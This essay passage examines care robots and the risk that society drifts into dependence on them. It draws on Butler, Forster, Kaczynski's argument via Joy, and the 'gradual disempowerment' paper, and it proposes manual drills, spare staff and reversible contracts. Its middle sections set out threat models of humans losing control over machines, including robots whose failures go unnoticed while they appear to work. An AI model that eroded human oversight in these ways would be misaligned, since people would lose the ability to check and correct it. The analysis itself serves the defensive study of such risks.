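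HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, notes that people who rely less on others can become dependent on the robot instead. Members of its focus groups worried about losing skills such as cooking and reasoning, and one asked whether new and possibly better skills might make up for the loss. These are opinions rather than measurements. A resident who learns to direct a robot arm by voice has gained a skill, but she can't use it when the robot is broken.

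People get used to a care robot's mistakes. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), younger adults' trust in a bathing robot dropped when it began making deliberate errors, then returned to its original level while the errors continued. Older adults' trust in a feeding robot showed no statistically significant change. This could be overtrust, or people may have correctly learned that the errors did them no harm. In a real home, the same tolerance might keep a resident from mentioning that a robot was slowly getting worse. Attachment to the robot could make her more reluctant to mention it. In *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces*, Yap (2026) reports experts' concern about older people and children becoming emotionally attached to humanoids.

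A care home can use robots and still keep staff who know the work. Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots had more employees and kept them longer. Staff also spent a larger share of their time on direct care, and the homes used restraints less. However, better-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, and many of these robots only monitor residents.

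### How a society might drift into dependence

A care company can hire carers back if other employers have kept training them. The more worrying possibility is that a whole society gives up manual work in this way. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. Each time people hand a task to robots, the decision is reasonable on its own, because the robots do the task better, more safely or more cheaply.
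2. Once robots do the task, people lose the skill, and the schools, firms and equipment that supported manual work disappear.
3. The manual alternative is now worse, so the next handover looks even more reasonable.
4. The cost of taking the work back grows with each handover, until refusing the robots is too costly for anyone.

A society could therefore end up unable to do without robots, even if it would have rejected that outcome at the start.

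A decision that makes sense for each company can leave them all worse off. Suppose each of ten care companies can save £100,000 a year by replacing its night carers with robots. Each switch shrinks the local supply of trained carers, which costs each of the ten companies £15,000 a year in longer and more expensive emergencies. A company that switches therefore gains £100,000 − £15,000 = £85,000 a year, whatever the others do. But if all ten switch, each saves £100,000 and loses 10 × £15,000 = £150,000, leaving it £50,000 a year worse off than if none had switched.

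The argument is much older than robots. Samuel Butler made an early version of it in "Darwin among the Machines", a half-satirical letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He described people becoming more subservient to machines day by day as they spent their lives tending them, and he called for the destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone replied that this was impossible, the reply proved that the servitude had already begun. This is the fourth premise, but the reply proves less than Butler claimed, because people may be unable to give something up and still be much better off for having it.

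E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" is mostly about the second premise. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine any longer. When it starts to go wrong, people complain, then get used to each defect. Then the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down, and when the Machine stops, nearly everyone below ground dies. Forster describes overtrust, lost skill and lost institutions together, which makes the story powerful but makes it harder to see that any one of them might be prevented separately.

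Bill Joy's essay of 2000, which also spread the fear of grey goo, quoted a version of this argument by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy condemned the crimes but thought that the reasoning deserved an answer. In Kaczynski's version, people let machines make more decisions because the machines decide better, until the decisions needed to keep society running are too complex for people to make. Switching the machines off would then amount to suicide, even though people had neither handed over power deliberately nor lost it in a revolt. Kaczynski adds to Butler and Forster the idea that people lose the ability to judge as well as the ability to do the work.

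*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If machines did this work, people could still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have less leverage. This could happen without anyone intending it, because firms and countries that keep people in charge may lose out to competitors that do not. The paper is about AI in general, but replacing people in physical work would require robots.

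They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A teenager who thinks robots will soon do most care work may choose another career, and a college may close its care course. Skills could then disappear before robots can replace them, or even if robots never do.

People also cannot rely on one institution to make up for another. If a government taxed the profits of automation and paid everyone an income, people would not go hungry. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. They compare this with governments funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people.

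These accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises gradual scenarios, identifies this as an assumption they share. If robots stayed at 99% reliability, companies would have to keep people to deal with the remaining 1%, and the drift might stop there. Even a drift that stopped partway could do harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a single critical event causes a catastrophe. A fleet-wide failure like the one that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco could be such an event if it happened where no one could do the work by hand.

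The fourth premise is the weakest, because some skills are much harder to recover than others. A new care assistant can learn the basics in a few months, but a surgeon needs a decade or more of training and experienced surgeons to learn from. A society that had lost both skills could staff its care homes again fairly quickly, but it would need a generation to rebuild surgery.

### Electricity, sewers and machines that decide

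People already depend on systems they could not replace. A large city could not survive for long without electricity or sewers, and hardly anyone who lives there could repair either. Few people regard this as a disaster, and most would rightly refuse to give up either system. Not every lost skill matters. Hardly anyone can shoe a horse, but nobody needs to, because people don't go back to horses when their cars break down.

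This reply defeats any argument that dependence is bad in itself. Dependence on sewers is fairly safe because they rarely fail, people notice when they do, thousands of engineers understand them, and different firms can repair the same pipe. Hospitals keep generators because electricity sometimes fails. Depending on a robot vacuum cleaner that does one job and never changes is not very different, and its owner can always use a broom.

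Unlike a blocked sewer, which people can smell, a robot that makes decisions can fail while appearing to work. For example, a robot that feeds care home residents slightly too fast still serves every meal. To notice the mistake, a carer has to know how fast someone with a weak swallow should eat, which carers learn by feeding people. If robots take over all the feeding, the home loses the skill it needs to manage without them and to check their work, so its control over them weakens too.

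Robots that keep learning make this worse. A sewer pipe will work the same way next year, but a robot's policy may change every month, and the staff's idea of normal behaviour changes with it. If the robots serve lunch a minute faster after each update, carers hired later will never have seen it served at the original pace.

A company can make its robots more like sewers by freezing their policy and limiting their tasks. But it would give up much of what makes flexible, learning robots worth buying, and competitors might not accept the same limits. The comparison with electricity is therefore reassuring about some robots, but not necessarily about a humanoid that decides how to care for someone.

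### Drills, spare staff and contracts

Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual work in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The care company can afford something similar. If an idle robot costs £100 a day, one full day a month without robots would cost 200 × £100 × 12 = £240,000 a year. Serving one lunch a week by hand would take two hours out of the robots' 20-hour day and cost 200 × £100 × 0.1 × 52 = £104,000 a year. The weekly lunch is cheaper and gives carers more frequent practice, but it doesn't show whether the homes can get through a night without robots. Adding one full day and night without them each year would test that and cost another £20,000.

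The company should run these drills with its own staff, because a drill with temporary agency carers doesn't test whether its own staff can manage without robots. Carers can practise the most dangerous lifts on a weighted dummy, but no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For a carer, that might mean knowing which residents need help first when there are too few people to help everyone.

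Drills are no use if the company has too few staff to take over when the robots fail. Paying people to wait for a failure would be expensive, and they would lose their skills while waiting. The company would do better to employ carers for work that robots do badly and that can be put off for a day, such as conversation, outings and helping residents to exercise. In an emergency, these carers could switch to meals and lifting, and residents would benefit from their usual work the rest of the year.

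A reversible contract lets the company pause or reduce its use of robots without a penalty, and it should leave enough time to restore manual work. If the supplier can withdraw with three months' notice but recruiting and training carers takes six, the homes will have neither robots nor enough carers for three months. The company could negotiate a longer notice period or keep enough trained staff to cover the gap. Even with the right to go back, the company will struggle to do so if it has sold its hoists and the local college has closed its course for carers.

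These measures cost money, so a care company that pays for them may lose business to one that does not, as one would expect from the drift argument. This is a reason for regulators to require manual drills in every care home that relies on robots, as many already require fire drills.
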